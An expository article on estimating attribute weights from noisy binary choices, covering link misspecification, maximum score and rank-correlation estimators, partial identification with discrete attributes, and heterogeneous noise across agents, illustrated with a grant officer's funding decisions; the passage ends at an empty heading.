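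These are worst cases over all possible links. If the officer follows the logistic link with s = 1, R² is about 0.40 and the bound allows an error of 20 degrees. But least squares gives a ratio of 3.5, only 2.5 degrees off. If she never errs, the ratio is 4.33, an error of 5.4 degrees.

The error can exceed the 12.5 degrees that Duan and Li also give as the maximum on this square for links that never decrease. Suppose the officer tosses a coin whenever the score gap is below 3 points and never errs when it is larger. The coin tosses average out, so the least-squares direction depends only on the pairs beyond the threshold. Those with a positive gap fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2/3, 1). Its centroid is (8/9, 2/3), so the fitted ratio is 1.33 and the error is 18.4 degrees. People who can't perceive small differences might choose roughly this way.

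More data don't reduce this kind of error. Duan and Li calculate that with two attributes on the square, the worst-case bias is as large as the sampling error after only 12 or 13 comparisons. With larger samples, the bias from a poor link can exceed the sampling error.

### Designing the comparisons

An analyst who writes the questions can make the linear-mean condition hold. With two attributes, the simplest method is to draw the direction of each d at random from a full circle and choose its length independently. The units of the attributes don't matter, because changing them turns the circle into an ellipse, which also satisfies the condition. Rounding to whole-number scores breaks the symmetry slightly, so longer differences are better on coarse scales, as long as the officer still makes some errors.

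Half of the pairs in a circular design are one-sided, meaning one project is better on both benefits, and people rarely err on those. The analyst can make such pairs less common by drawing the differences from a normal distribution with a negative correlation, so that the project with more health benefit usually has less nature benefit. A correlation of −0.8 reduces the share of one-sided pairs to about a fifth and keeps the distribution elliptical. Deleting the one-sided pairs would make the distribution non-elliptical, because only two opposite quarters of the circle would remain.

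Small score gaps also help preserve the direction under a wrong link, because every smooth link is nearly linear close to zero. If the analyst in the opening example had used d = (0.3, 0) and (0.3, −0.6), the probit ratio would have been 3.02 instead of 3.17. However, smaller gaps bring the choice probabilities closer to 50%, so the analyst needs more choices to estimate the weights with the same precision.

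There are fewer options when the record already exists. Shao and colleagues suggest transforming the attributes to bring them closer to normal, or reweighting the observations so that their weighted distribution is close to elliptical. Transforming is risky here. If the officer's score is linear in the number of patients, replacing that number with its logarithm fixes the distribution but makes the score model wrong. Reweighting doesn't change the score model, but it can't add kinds of pair that the record lacks.

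Stoker's alternative uses the density of d directly and doesn't need it to be elliptical. The density must be smooth and fall to zero at the edges, so the method would not work on the evenly filled square. An analyst who designs the comparisons knows the density exactly, and can use the ratio from Stoker's method as a benchmark for the logit and probit fits. If either fit gives a clearly different ratio, its link is suspect.

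## When no link is assumed: majority choices and the maximum score method

An analyst who distrusts every formula for the link can make a weaker assumption instead. How much the analyst can then learn from the choices depends on that assumption. Suppose again that the grant officer funds the first project with probability 0.731 at both (1, −2) and (0, 1).

| Assumption | What the analyst uses | What follows |
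|---|---|---|
| Median condition | The first project wins a majority at both pairs | The weight ratio is above 2 |
| One unknown increasing link for all pairs | The two probabilities are equal | The ratio is exactly 3 |
| Logistic link | Both probabilities are 0.731 | w/s = (3, 1) |

The second row repeats Debreu's argument that equal probabilities imply equal score gaps. The first row uses only the direction of each majority. The majority at (1, −2) shows that w₁ − 2w₂ is positive, and the majority at (0, 1) shows that w₂ is positive.

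In the earlier case, she finds (0, 1) easier to judge and funds the first project there 95 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes one increasing link must conclude that the gap at (0, 1) is larger than the gap at (1, −2), so w₂ > w₁ − 2w₂ and the ratio is below 3. This rules out her true ratio of 3. The median condition still correctly gives a ratio above 2.

### What the median condition allows

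Under the median condition, the officer funds the project with the higher score more than half the time for every pair. Econometricians usually state this as the assumption that the noise in the score difference has a unique median of zero for every d. The noise then raises or lowers the score difference equally often, so P is above 1/2 when w·d is positive, equal to 1/2 when it is zero and below 1/2 when it is negative. The shape and spread of the noise can change from pair to pair.

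The probability of choosing an option can fall as its score rises. Manski and Thompson (1985), in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*, simulate an agent who accepts an option when 1 + z plus noise is positive, where z is an attribute. In one design, the spread of the noise grows exponentially with z. The probability of acceptance rises until z reaches 0 and then falls towards 1/2, although the score keeps rising. No increasing link fits this agent, but the median condition holds at every z.

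They fitted a logit model to several agents of this kind. Its bias varied substantially with how the noise depended on z and with the range of z in the sample. The bias in finite samples was very close to the bias with unlimited data, so larger samples would not have helped.

### Counting agreements

Charles Manski proposed the maximum score estimator in 1975 and gave a complete proof of its consistency in 1985. It chooses the direction whose deterministic predictions agree with the most observed choices. Let yᵢ be 1 if the officer funds the first project in entry i of the record and −1 if she funds the second. The estimator picks the weights v, scaled to length 1, that maximise

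S(v) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ sgn(v·dᵢ)

where sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Each agreement adds 1/n to the score and each disagreement subtracts 1/n.

Suppose the officer sees four pairs on ten days each. She funds the first project nine times at (1, −1), seven times at (1, −2), three times at (1, −4) and once at (1, −5). If both weights are positive, the numbers of agreements are:

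| Weight ratio | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | (1, −4) | (1, −5) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| 1 to 2 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| 2 to 4 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 32 |
| 4 to 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| Above 5 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 20 |

Weights with other signs score at most 20, so the estimate is the whole range of ratios between 2 and 4. No weights reproduce this record exactly, but the method still fits the weighted-score model to it and treats the eight remaining disagreements as errors.

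As the data grow, S(v) converges to the average of (2P − 1) sgn(v·d). A pair contributes |2P − 1| to this average if v predicts the majority choice and −|2P − 1| if v predicts the minority choice. The true weights predict the majority choice for every pair, so no other weights can give a higher average.

A logit fit also favors weights that agree with the choices, but its penalty for a disagreement grows with the predicted lead. If the fitted weights give the losing project a lead of 10 noise units, that one choice adds about 10 to the logit loss, compared with 1.3 for a lead of 1. The maximum score method counts both disagreements the same, so a few careless choices on easy pairs have little effect on the estimated weights.

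The count is hard to maximise because it changes in jumps and gives a search no slope to follow. With two attributes, the direction is an angle, and the prediction for each pair flips only where v is perpendicular to d. An analyst can sort the angles where this happens and count the agreements in each interval between neighbouring angles. For more attributes, Manski and Thompson's program searches a series of circles through the best direction found so far, then tries random circles in case it has missed the maximum. Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Studies that use modern integer programming typically stop at about 1,000 choices and a modest number of weights.

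### When majorities fix the direction

Manski's proof that majority choices identify the direction of the weights assumes two things about the recorded choices. The attribute differences must span the whole space, as they must when the link is known. At least one attribute with a nonzero weight must also vary continuously over the whole number line, whatever the values of the other attributes.

When the first project has three fewer points of nature benefit, the officer chooses it more often than not once its lead in health benefit passes 1 point. An officer with weights (2, 1) switches at 1.5 points. Among these pairs, the two officers' majority choices differ only when the health lead is between 1 and 1.5. Because the health lead varies continuously, such pairs are certain to occur, however close the two switching points are.

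The range matters because the analyst doesn't know where the switch will be. If nature weighed 30 times as much as health, the switch would come at a health lead of 90 points. If the officer ignored health, no health lead would change her majority choice, which is why the continuous attribute must have a nonzero weight.

These conditions are sufficient but stronger than necessary. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a record covering every small difference around zero is enough, because any two directions of w imply different majority choices for some of those differences. As with error-free choices, the length of w remains unknown.

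### The cube-root rate

The maximum score estimator converges slowly. Suppose the analyst's direction is off by a small angle ε. Its predictions differ from those of the true direction on a share of pairs proportional to ε. These pairs are all close to ties, so the officer's majorities on them are also small, with margins proportional to ε. On average, then, the wrong direction loses a share of agreements proportional to ε². But chance makes the difference between the two counts fluctuate by an amount proportional to √(ε/n). The loss stands out from this fluctuation only when

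ε² > √(ε/n), or ε > n^(−1/3)

up to constant factors. The typical error therefore shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, and halving it takes eight times as many choices, not the usual four. For a smooth criterion such as the logit likelihood, the fluctuation is proportional to ε/√n, and the same comparison gives the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard proved the cube-root rate in 1990. They also showed that the estimator's errors do not follow a normal distribution, even in large samples. The ordinary bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the recorded choices, fails for this estimator.

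In 1992 Joel Horowitz improved the maximum score estimator by replacing the jump in sgn with a smooth curve that gets steeper as the sample grows. His estimator is approximately normal in large samples and converges faster if the noise distribution is smooth enough. If the distribution can be differentiated roughly s times, the error shrinks like n^(−s/(2s+1)). For s = 2 this is n^(−2/5), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many choices. The rate approaches n^(−1/2) as s rises but never reaches it, and Horowitz noted that no estimator can beat n^(−s/(2s+1)) in the worst case without further assumptions. The analyst has to choose how steep to make the curve.

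### Concave surrogates

Liu and colleagues reach the usual rate by adding such assumptions. They replace the count of agreements with the average of φ(v·d) over entries where the agent chose the first option and φ(−v·d) over the rest, where φ is a smooth, increasing and strictly concave function. This criterion has a single maximum, which ordinary software can find. One of their choices is

φ(u) = −ln(1 + e^(−u))

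With this φ, the criterion is the log-likelihood of a logit model, so their result partly describes when a plain logit fit recovers the direction that the maximum score method estimates.

It does so if P depends on d only through w·d and lies on the correct side of 1/2, and if the attribute differences satisfy the linear-mean condition that Li and Duan also used. The gain in speed therefore requires stronger assumptions than the median condition alone, which allows the noise to differ between two pairs with the same score difference. Under the stronger assumptions, P must be the same for both pairs.

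In simulations with normal attributes and logistic noise, the typical error of the maximum score estimate fell from 21.4 degrees with 250 choices to 13.9 degrees with 1,000, close to the cube-root prediction. The logit estimate's error fell from 11.6 to 5.8 degrees. The paper reports smaller errors for two other surrogates, 5.2 and 4.7 degrees with 1,000 choices. These figures are puzzling because the logit fit is the maximum-likelihood estimate under logistic noise, and standard theory makes it unlikely that another smooth estimator's error would be almost a fifth smaller in a sample of that size.

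### Attributes with few values

Many attributes take only a few values, such as the number of children in a household or a project's score out of 10. *Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors* (Komarova, 2009) studies what can be learned from majority choices in this case. The majority choice in each distinct pair adds one linear inequality on the weights, as an error-free choice does, so even unlimited data leave a cone of possible weights. Fixing one weight at 1 turns this cone into a polyhedron.

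Komarova finds the range of each weight by eliminating the others one at a time. Suppose the agency adds jobs as a third attribute. The analyst fixes the health weight at 1 and writes a and b for the weights on nature and jobs. A majority at (0, 1, −1) implies a > b, and one at (1, −1, −1) implies a < 1 − b. Since a lies between b and 1 − b, b must be less than 1 − b, so the jobs weight is less than half the health weight.

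In one of her examples, an agent has weights of 1, 1.25 and −0.5, and there are 88 possible combinations of attributes. With the first weight fixed at 1, even unlimited data would show only that the second lies between 1 and 1.6 and the third between −0.6 and about −0.43. Her formulas show that these ranges narrow as one attribute takes more closely spaced values. If the grant officer's ratio were 3.1, whole-number scores would place it between 3 and 3.33, and scores to the nearest half point would place it between 3 and 3.17.

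The sample size matters less here than in the continuous case, because the analyst only needs to find the majority choice at each of a fixed list of pairs. Komarova proves that if no choice probability is exactly 1/2, the chance that the maximum score estimate differs from the true set of possible weights falls exponentially with the number of choices. If P is 0.731, the chance that the first project fails to win a majority in 100 days is less than one in a million.

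A range of weights can still be enough to predict a new choice. Horowitz and Lee calculate the lowest and highest score differences that the inequalities allow for a new pair by solving two linear programs, which computers can do quickly even when the programs are large. If both values have the same sign, the prediction is clear. Otherwise the analyst can decline to predict, and Horowitz and Lee give conditions under which declining minimises the worst-case regret.

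For example, if the officer's ratio is known to lie between 2 and 4 and her nature weight is fixed at 1, the score difference at d = (1, −5) is between −3 and −1, so the analyst predicts a majority for the second project. For projects A and B, where d = (2, −5), the difference is between −1 and 3, so the analyst should look for more evidence.

### Exact ties

At (1, −3), where the officer's scores tie, she funds each project half the time. Under the median condition, this fixes her ratio at 3. The tie doesn't help maximize the maximum score criterion, because 2P − 1 is zero at that pair and the pair contributes the same amount for every v. If the record also contains (1, −2) and (1, −4), then with unlimited data the criterion is as high for any ratio between 2 and 4 as for the true one.

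In a finite sample, the estimator behaves worse than this. Suppose the officer sees each pair on a million days and funds the first project 500,400 times at (1, −3). The criterion favours predicting the first project there, so the estimate is the whole range of ratios between 3 and 4. If she had funded it 499,600 times, the estimate would have been the range between 2 and 3. The two results are equally likely, however many days are observed.

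Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2022, revised June 2026) prove a general version of this result in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*. With discrete attributes and exact ties, the maximum score estimate can keep jumping between a fixed collection of regions as the sample grows. The true set of possible weights lies on the boundary of every region. They also find this problem in related estimators for choices over time and choices among several options.

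Their remedy relies on the regions sharing this boundary. The analyst draws many smaller samples from the record and calculates the maximum score estimate for each one. The analyst then chooses a share above one half and keeps only the weights that appear in more than that share of the estimates. In the example, about half the estimates run from 2 to 3 and the other half from 3 to 4. If we include the endpoints, the ratio 3 is in all of them, and any other ratio is in at most about half.

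Each sample must be much smaller than the record. Suppose the analyst draws 10,000 days for each pair from the million-day record with 500,400 choices of the first project. About 53 per cent of the estimates run from 3 to 4, so a threshold of 75 per cent leaves only the ratio 3. With samples of a million days, the small accidental lead in the original record matters much more, so about 79 per cent of the estimates run from 3 to 4 and the analyst would keep that whole range.

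Khan and colleagues applied the method to the 2019 UK general election to study whether support for leaving the European Union made Labour less likely to keep a constituency. The resulting set of weights was a proper subset of the maximum score set and had fewer dimensions. It supported a conclusion about Labour-held constituencies that the maximum score estimate did not support.

Horowitz and Lee assume there are no exact ties. They accept that a tie would narrow the range of weights, but observed frequencies almost never equal 1/2, so the analyst would have to decide how close to 1/2 counts as a tie. Ties seem most plausible when an agent's weights form simple ratios. An officer whose weights have a ratio of 3.1 is never indifferent between projects with different whole-number scores, so there would be no tie to narrow the range.

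### Inference without large samples

Rosen and Ura (2020), in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*, point out that any dataset contains only finitely many attribute values, which could not satisfy the continuity condition if they were the whole population. They therefore ask which weights the median condition allows for the recorded pairs. Their test is valid for any sample size and does not require continuous attributes or a single identified direction.

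Suppose an analyst tests whether the officer's ratio is 1.5. With that ratio, the second project has the higher score at (1, −2), so she should fund the first project at most half the time. If she funds the first project on 15 of 20 days, the analyst can reject the ratio at the 5 per cent level, because 20 fair coin tosses produce 15 or more heads only 2.1 per cent of the time. The analyst can reject every other positive ratio below 2 on the same evidence.

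The full test compares many weighted groups of choices with the hypothesis and uses the largest violation. The analyst simulates coin tosses to find how large this violation could be by chance, so the cube-root theory isn't needed. Horowitz and Lee caution that finite-sample methods of this kind usually give wide ranges in moderate-sized samples, because they must hold for the least favourable noise that the assumptions permit.

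No valid test can distinguish between weights that predict the same majorities on all the recorded pairs. Rosen and Ura prove that a test with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the true weights also rejects any other weights that predict the same majorities at most 5 per cent of the time. If the record contains only (1, −2) and (1, −4), ratios of 3 and 2.5 predict the same majorities, so no valid test can tell an officer with a ratio of 3 from one with a ratio of 2.5.

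### One unknown link for every pair

The analyst can learn more by assuming that the same increasing link applies to every pair, even without knowing its formula. A higher choice probability then always means a larger score difference. Suppose the officer funds the first project 95.3 per cent of the time at (1, 0) and 88.1 per cent at (0, 2). Then w₁ > 2w₂. Under the median condition, the analyst could conclude from these two pairs only that both weights are positive.

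Comparing two pairs in this way gives the same information as the majority choice at a new pair whose d is the difference between the two original d's. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, the entries of this new d can be as large as 20. For an officer with a ratio of 3.1, the upper limit falls from 3.33 to 3.17. Half-point scores would bring the same improvement under the median condition.

The maximum rank correlation estimator, which Aaron Han introduced in 1987, applies this idea to individual choices. If the officer funded the first project in one entry and the second project in another, the former entry is more likely to have the larger w·d, because the link is increasing. The estimator chooses the direction v that makes v·d larger in the former entry for as many such pairs of entries as possible. According to Komarova, its standard theory requires the same spanning and continuity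 conditions as maximum score.

Stoker's method, which does not need elliptical attribute differences, uses the average marginal effect of each attribute. For health, the chain rule gives the marginal effect as

∂P/∂d₁ = F′(w·d/s) × w₁/s

The slope for nature has the same form, with w₂ in place of w₁. Averaged over the pairs in the record, the two slopes are γw₁ and γw₂, where γ is the average of F′(w·d/s)/s. Their ratio is therefore w₁/w₂, whatever the link.

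It looks as if the analyst must estimate the whole function P to find its slopes, but integration by parts avoids this. Let p(d) be the density of the attribute differences. If it falls to zero at the edges of its range, then

E(∂P/∂d₁) = ∫ (∂P/∂d₁) p = −∫ P (∂p/∂d₁) = E(P × ℓ₁)

where ℓ₁ = −∂ln p/∂d₁. Now let y be 1 if the officer funds the first project and 0 if she funds the second. Since P is the average of y at each d, the right side equals E(yℓ₁). The analyst only needs to multiply each choice by ℓ₁ and take the average, then do the same for nature.

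If the differences are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, ℓ₁ is d₁. The formula then becomes the average of yd, which is why least squares gave the right direction for normal differences. If the differences follow independent standard logistic distributions, ℓ₁ is tanh(d₁/2), which stays between −1 and 1, so very large differences have less influence than in least squares.

Stoker requires only that the average slope of the link be nonzero, so the link need not increase everywhere. But the method can't recover the weight of an attribute with only a few values, because the density has no slope in that attribute. The analyst can still estimate the relative weights of the continuous attributes by using their density given the discrete ones.

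Single-index estimators recover the link and the direction together. In Klein and Spady's 1993 version, for each candidate direction v, the analyst estimates from the record how often the agent chooses the first option at each value of v·d. The analyst then calculates how probable this curve makes the observed choices and picks the direction that makes them most probable. A wrong direction groups pairs with different choice probabilities, so its curve predicts the individual choices less well. Under its assumptions, the method reaches the usual n^(−1/2) rate, but the analyst must decide how much to smooth the curve.

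With discrete attributes, the data narrow down the weights largely because the link is assumed to be increasing. Komarova cites a 1988 result by Bierens and Hartog showing that if the link can have any shape, almost every set of weights fits the data. Any weights that give each recorded d a different score will fit, because the link can take the observed choice probability at each score.

If the noise varies from pair to pair, assuming a common link can exclude the true weights. In Komarova's simulation of 5,000 choices, the agent again had weights of 1, 1.25 and −0.5, and the noise had a median of zero but a spread that depended on the attributes. The maximum score estimate for the third weight ran from −0.6 to about −0.43, which includes the true value. Maximum rank correlation gave a much narrower range, −0.5714 to −0.5001, which just misses it. The logit estimate was −0.54. This is only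 one simulated record, but a user of the rank method could not have told that the narrower range was wrong.

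## When noise differs between agents, situations and comparisons

Two grant officers both have weights (3, 1), so they would give every project the same score, but the second chooses less consistently. The first has a noise scale of 1 and the second a noise scale of 2. At d = (1, −2), the first officer funds the higher-scoring project 73 per cent of the time and the second 62 per cent. An observer who fits a logit model to a long record from each officer gets (3, 1) for the first and (1.5, 0.5) for the second, which makes the second officer seem to care half as much about both health and nature.

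A third officer, with weights (1.5, 0.5) and a noise scale of 1, would produce the same record as the second. Each fit recovers w/s, so a difference between two officers' coefficients could come from their weights, their noise or both. The noise scale cancels when one of an officer's coefficients is divided by the other. This ratio is 3 for all three officers, and it can be compared across agents even when their noise differs.

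Differences in noise can be large. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, trying to pick the one closer to a target angle. The task has a right answer, so differences in values should hardly matter. Xing fitted a logistic curve to each person's choices, and the steepest slope was six times the shallowest. Noisier agents also require more data. Xing proves a lower bound on the number of choices an observer needs to learn which of two options is better, and for small score gaps this bound grows with the square of s. The bound is about four times as high for the second officer as for the first.

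### Testing whether two agents share a direction

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test in 1993 for whether two records of choices could come from proportional weights. The analyst first fits a separate logit model to each record. The analyst then multiplies every attribute difference in the second record by a positive number k, combines the two records and fits a single logit model, trying different values of k to find the best fit. For the first two officers, the weights (3, 1) fit both records when k = 0.5.

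If the combined model fits much worse than the two separate ones, the officers' weights have different ratios. Otherwise, the analyst can test whether k is 1. With m attributes, the separate models have 2m coefficients and the combined model has m + 1, so the first step tests m − 1 restrictions, one for each independent ratio of weights. Analysts usually interpret k = 0.5 as twice the noise, but k would also be 0.5 if the third officer had the same noise and weights half as large.

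### Men, women and promotion

Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, brought the problem to sociologists' attention with data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists at American universities. In a logit model of promotion to associate professor, each additional article raised a man's odds of promotion in a given year by 7.6 per cent and a woman's by only 3.5 per cent. The women's other coefficients were also smaller in size, including those for years in the job and the prestige of the department. Allison thought that women's careers probably varied more for reasons missing from the data. This would shrink all their coefficients together, and could produce the gap even if departments gave men's and women's articles equal weight.

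He then fitted a model in which men and women had the same underlying coefficients but different amounts of noise. He estimated the women's noise scale at about 1.35 times the men's, and a test did not reject this model in favour of one with different coefficients (p = 0.13). When he also let the effect of articles differ, the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level, but this is only weak evidence that the effects were equal, because the estimated effect was still 43 per cent smaller for women.

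To separate weights from noise, Allison has to assume that at least one underlying coefficient is the same in both groups. Suppose the logit coefficients on health and nature are 3 and 1 for one officer, and 1.5 and 1 for another. If the analyst assumes that both officers value health equally, the second must have twice the first's noise and a nature weight of 2. If the analyst instead assumes that they value nature equally, their noise is the same and the second officer's health weight is 1.5. Both accounts fit the choices equally well, and both give the second officer a ratio of health to nature of 1.5.

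Williams (2009) warned that Allison's method "can have serious problems" and advised against using it routinely. *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* places the method in a larger class of models that let the noise depend on measured characteristics such as experience. But an analyst using these models still needs assumptions about which characteristics change the noise and which change the weights.

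In *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, Kuha and Mills (2017) reply that most researchers do not face this problem. They imagine two flawless randomised trials in which a treatment multiplies the odds of success by six in one group and by four in the other. The treatment's effect on those odds is larger in the first group, whatever else influences success. The comparison becomes doubtful, they argue, only when a researcher wants to measure effects on an unobserved continuous variable behind the outcome, such as the difference in utility between two products. An observer who wants to forecast the officers' decisions can therefore compare (3, 1) with (1.5, 0.5) directly, but one who wants to know how much each officer cares about health cannot. Kuha and Mills recommend measuring the unobserved variable better in such cases.

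### Estimating ratios directly

An analyst with many agents and only a few choices from each often uses a mixed logit model, which assumes that the scaled weights follow some distribution across the population and estimates that distribution. The ratio of two weights is then one random quantity divided by another. Suppose the denominator is the scaled nature weight, and it is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. It is negative for about 2.3 per cent of officers and so close to zero for some others that their ratios are enormous. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, point out that the average ratio is undefined in the equivalent case where the denominator is the weight on price.

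We can avoid the division by writing the scaled score difference as

w·d/s = b(rd₁ + d₂)

where r = w₁/w₂ is the ratio and b = w₂/s. The analyst then chooses distributions for r and b instead of for the two scaled weights. Economists use this form with money as the second attribute, so that r is the amount an agent would pay for one more unit of the first. For a single agent whose nature weight is positive, the two forms are equivalent. For a population, however, a normal distribution for r is a different assumption from normal distributions for the weights.

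Train and Weeks (2005), in *Discrete Choice Models in Preference Space and Willingness-to-Pay Space*, compared the two approaches. Models with distributions for the weights fitted their data better, but models with distributions for willingness to pay gave more reasonable values for willingness to pay.

Hess and Train explain that estimating ratios directly only moves the noise scale into b, although some researchers believe it removes the scale from the model. Two officers with weights (3, 1) both have r = 3, but b is 1 for an officer whose noise scale is 1 and 0.5 for an officer whose noise scale is 2.

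### Noise and weights across a population

Some researchers have argued that much of the variation between consumers is variation in noise, which moves all of a person's scaled weights up or down together. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) introduced a model with a random noise scale as well as random weights, and compared it with simpler models on ten datasets. Many later papers used the model to report how much of the variation came from noise and how much from tastes.

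Hess and Train show that we can't make this division from choices alone. For example, every officer in one population could have weights (3, 1), with a noise scale of 1 for half of them and 2 for the rest. In a second population, every officer could have a noise scale of 1, with weights (3, 1) for half of them and (1.5, 0.5) for the rest. Each officer in the first population has a counterpart in the second with the same choice probabilities, so even an unlimited record of every officer's choices would leave the two populations indistinguishable.

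In real data, differences in noise are one of several reasons why weights may be correlated. Hess and Train give the example of people buying efficient appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond to attractive loans, which creates a positive correlation. Buyers who dislike borrowing prefer rebates, which creates a negative one. Differences in noise would add another positive correlation. If the overall correlation is 0.3, it is impossible to determine from the choices how much of it comes from each source.

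The generalised model produces an answer only because of the distributions it assumes. If the noise term is lognormal and the weights are normal, the estimated noise captures whatever variation looks more lognormal than normal. Most applications also assume that only noise makes the weights correlated. With ten attributes, this replaces 45 possible correlations with a single parameter, which picks up correlations from every source. Forbidding correlations altogether is also risky, because it can make the spread of the ratios too wide or too narrow.

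An analyst might instead ignore the differences and fit one logit model to everyone. For the first two officers, the average probability of funding the first project is 0.885 at (1, 0) and 0.677 at (0, 1). Fitting a logit to these averages gives weights of (2.04, 0.74) and a ratio of 2.76, although each officer's ratio is 3. The estimate is off because the logistic link is wrong for the averages. If both officers see the same pairs equally often, their average probability is an increasing function of w·d, but it isn't logistic. Methods that allow any increasing link can therefore recover the ratio of 3, and so can a logit fit if the attribute differences have an elliptical distribution.

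### Noise that depends on the comparison

Differences in noise between comparisons are more damaging. Suppose one officer finds nature benefits harder to judge than health benefits, so that s is 1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1). Her score differences are 3 and 1, so she funds the first project 95.3 per cent of the time at (1, 0) and 62.2 per cent at (0, 1). A logit model with a single noise scale converts these probabilities into weights of (3, 0.5), a ratio of 6.

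These weights give the first project a score lead of 3 − 4 × 0.5 = 1 at (1, −4), so the analyst predicts that she will fund it 73 per cent of the time. The true score difference is 3 − 4 × 1 = −1, so she usually funds the second project, whatever the noise scale at that pair. If s is 2 there and the analyst adds the pair to the record as often as the other two, the fitted ratio falls to 3.45, which is low enough to predict the right majority at (1, −4) but still above the true ratio of 3.

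The maximum score method avoids this error because dividing w·d by a positive noise scale never changes its sign. With this method, the first two pairs show only that both weights are positive, and the majority choice at (1, −4) shows that the ratio is below 4.

Uneven noise can make a fitted model misrank options even when most people choose the better option in every pair. In an example by Xing, options A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0. People choose A 60 per cent of the time against either B or C, but choose B over C 88 per cent of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B above A, because B's large lead over C outweighs its small deficit against A. Ranking the options by the majority choice in each pair would put A first.

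Under the logistic link with one noise scale, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to those of A over C. In this example, the sum is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the log-odds of A over C are only 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes on answers from 32 language models. The inconsistencies made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in simulations with sampling noise alone (p = 0.008). This rules out a single Bradley–Terry score for each model, but uneven attention may not be the reason, as Xing notes that combining votes from different people on different questions could also have caused the inconsistencies.

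### Weights that change from choice to choice

The officer's noise could be larger for nature because her nature weight fluctuates more. In a random-weights model, she draws new weights at each choice and always funds the project that scores higher with them. If the weights are normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score difference is also normal, with mean μ·d and variance d′Σd. The probability that it is positive is

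P = Φ(μ·d/√(d′Σd))

Suppose μ is (3, 1) and the weights vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for health and 2 for nature. Then the variance of the score difference is d′Σd = d₁² + 4d₂², so its standard deviation is 1 when d = (1, 0) and 2 when d = (0, 1), the same two noise scales as before.

When d doubles, μ·d and √(d′Σd) both double in this model, so the choice probability stays the same. In a model with a fixed link and noise scale, only the score difference doubles, so the probability moves away from 1/2. The next table compares the random-weights officer with one whose weights are fixed at (3, 1). The fixed-weights officer has a probit link with s = 4.12, chosen so that both officers have the same choice probability on the first pair.

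| d | Mean score difference | P with random weights | P with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (2, −4) | 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| (5, −10) | 5 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

About 40 choices at (1, −2) and another 40 at (5, −10) would usually be enough to tell these two officers apart, because the officer with fixed weights becomes more reliable as the projects differ more and the one with random weights does not.

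Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made a version of this property central to their 2006 theory of choice between lotteries. In their theory, the agent draws a new utility function for prizes at each choice and picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Random Choice and Differentiation*, restate its four conditions for options with numerical attributes:

- Linearity: mixing every option with the same extra option, in the same proportion, leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.
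- Continuity: small changes in the options cause only small changes in the probabilities.
- Monotonicity: adding an option to the menu never makes an existing option more likely to win.
- Extremeness: the agent never chooses an option that is a weighted average of others on the menu.

The doubling test follows from linearity. If we average both projects with the same third project, the third project cancels out of the attribute difference, and the difference halves.

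Gul and Pesendorfer showed that choice frequencies determine a unique distribution of preferences. Like other error-free choices, these choices do not determine the length of the weight vectors drawn. For normally distributed weights with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, He and Natenzon proved that choices between pairs determine μ and Σ up to a common scale, so multiplying μ by k and Σ by k² leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Pairwise choices therefore identify the direction of the average weights.

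Uniqueness depends on the agent's utility being linear. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, constructs two populations whose members violate expected utility theory. The first contains two equally common types, who rank some lotteries better than a certain prize differently, and also some lotteries worse than it. The second also contains two equally common types, each combining one original type's preferences above that prize with the other's preferences below it. The two populations have the same choice frequencies on every menu, even though nobody in one has the same preferences as anyone in the other. Lin also shows that choice frequencies can fit random expected utility perfectly even when nobody in the population maximises expected utility.

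Normal random weights satisfy the median condition, because P is above 1/2 exactly when μ·d is positive, so majority choices still identify the direction of μ. Least squares does not recover that direction, even when attribute differences are independent and normal, which is enough for it to do so when only the link is wrong. For the officer in the table, it would estimate the weight ratio as about 3.5 instead of 3.

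Other distributions of weights can violate the median condition. Suppose the agency adds jobs as a third attribute, and the officer is equally likely to draw (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) or (2, 1, 3) as her weights for health, nature and jobs. She compares three projects that each provide one point of a different benefit. She prefers the health project to the nature project, the nature project to the jobs project, and the jobs project to the health project, each two thirds of the time, so no fixed weights can predict all three majorities.

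The normal distribution also gives some agents implausible tastes. He and Natenzon use published estimates for the American car market, in which the weight on acceleration has a mean of 2.83 and a standard deviation of 4.63. If the weights are normally distributed, 27 per cent of buyers would prefer a slower car of the same size and price. Researchers often add a separate random term to each option's score. Doubling d then does make the officer somewhat more reliable, but as d grows her error rate approaches a positive limit instead of zero.

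Choices between pairs can't show that an agent's weights really fluctuate. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon also interpret the same formula as describing an agent with fixed weights μ who finds some trade-offs harder to evaluate than others, with √(d′Σd) as the noise scale. They show that for a given difference in utility, choices become less decisive as the two options' mixes of attributes become less alike.

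### Attention and defaults

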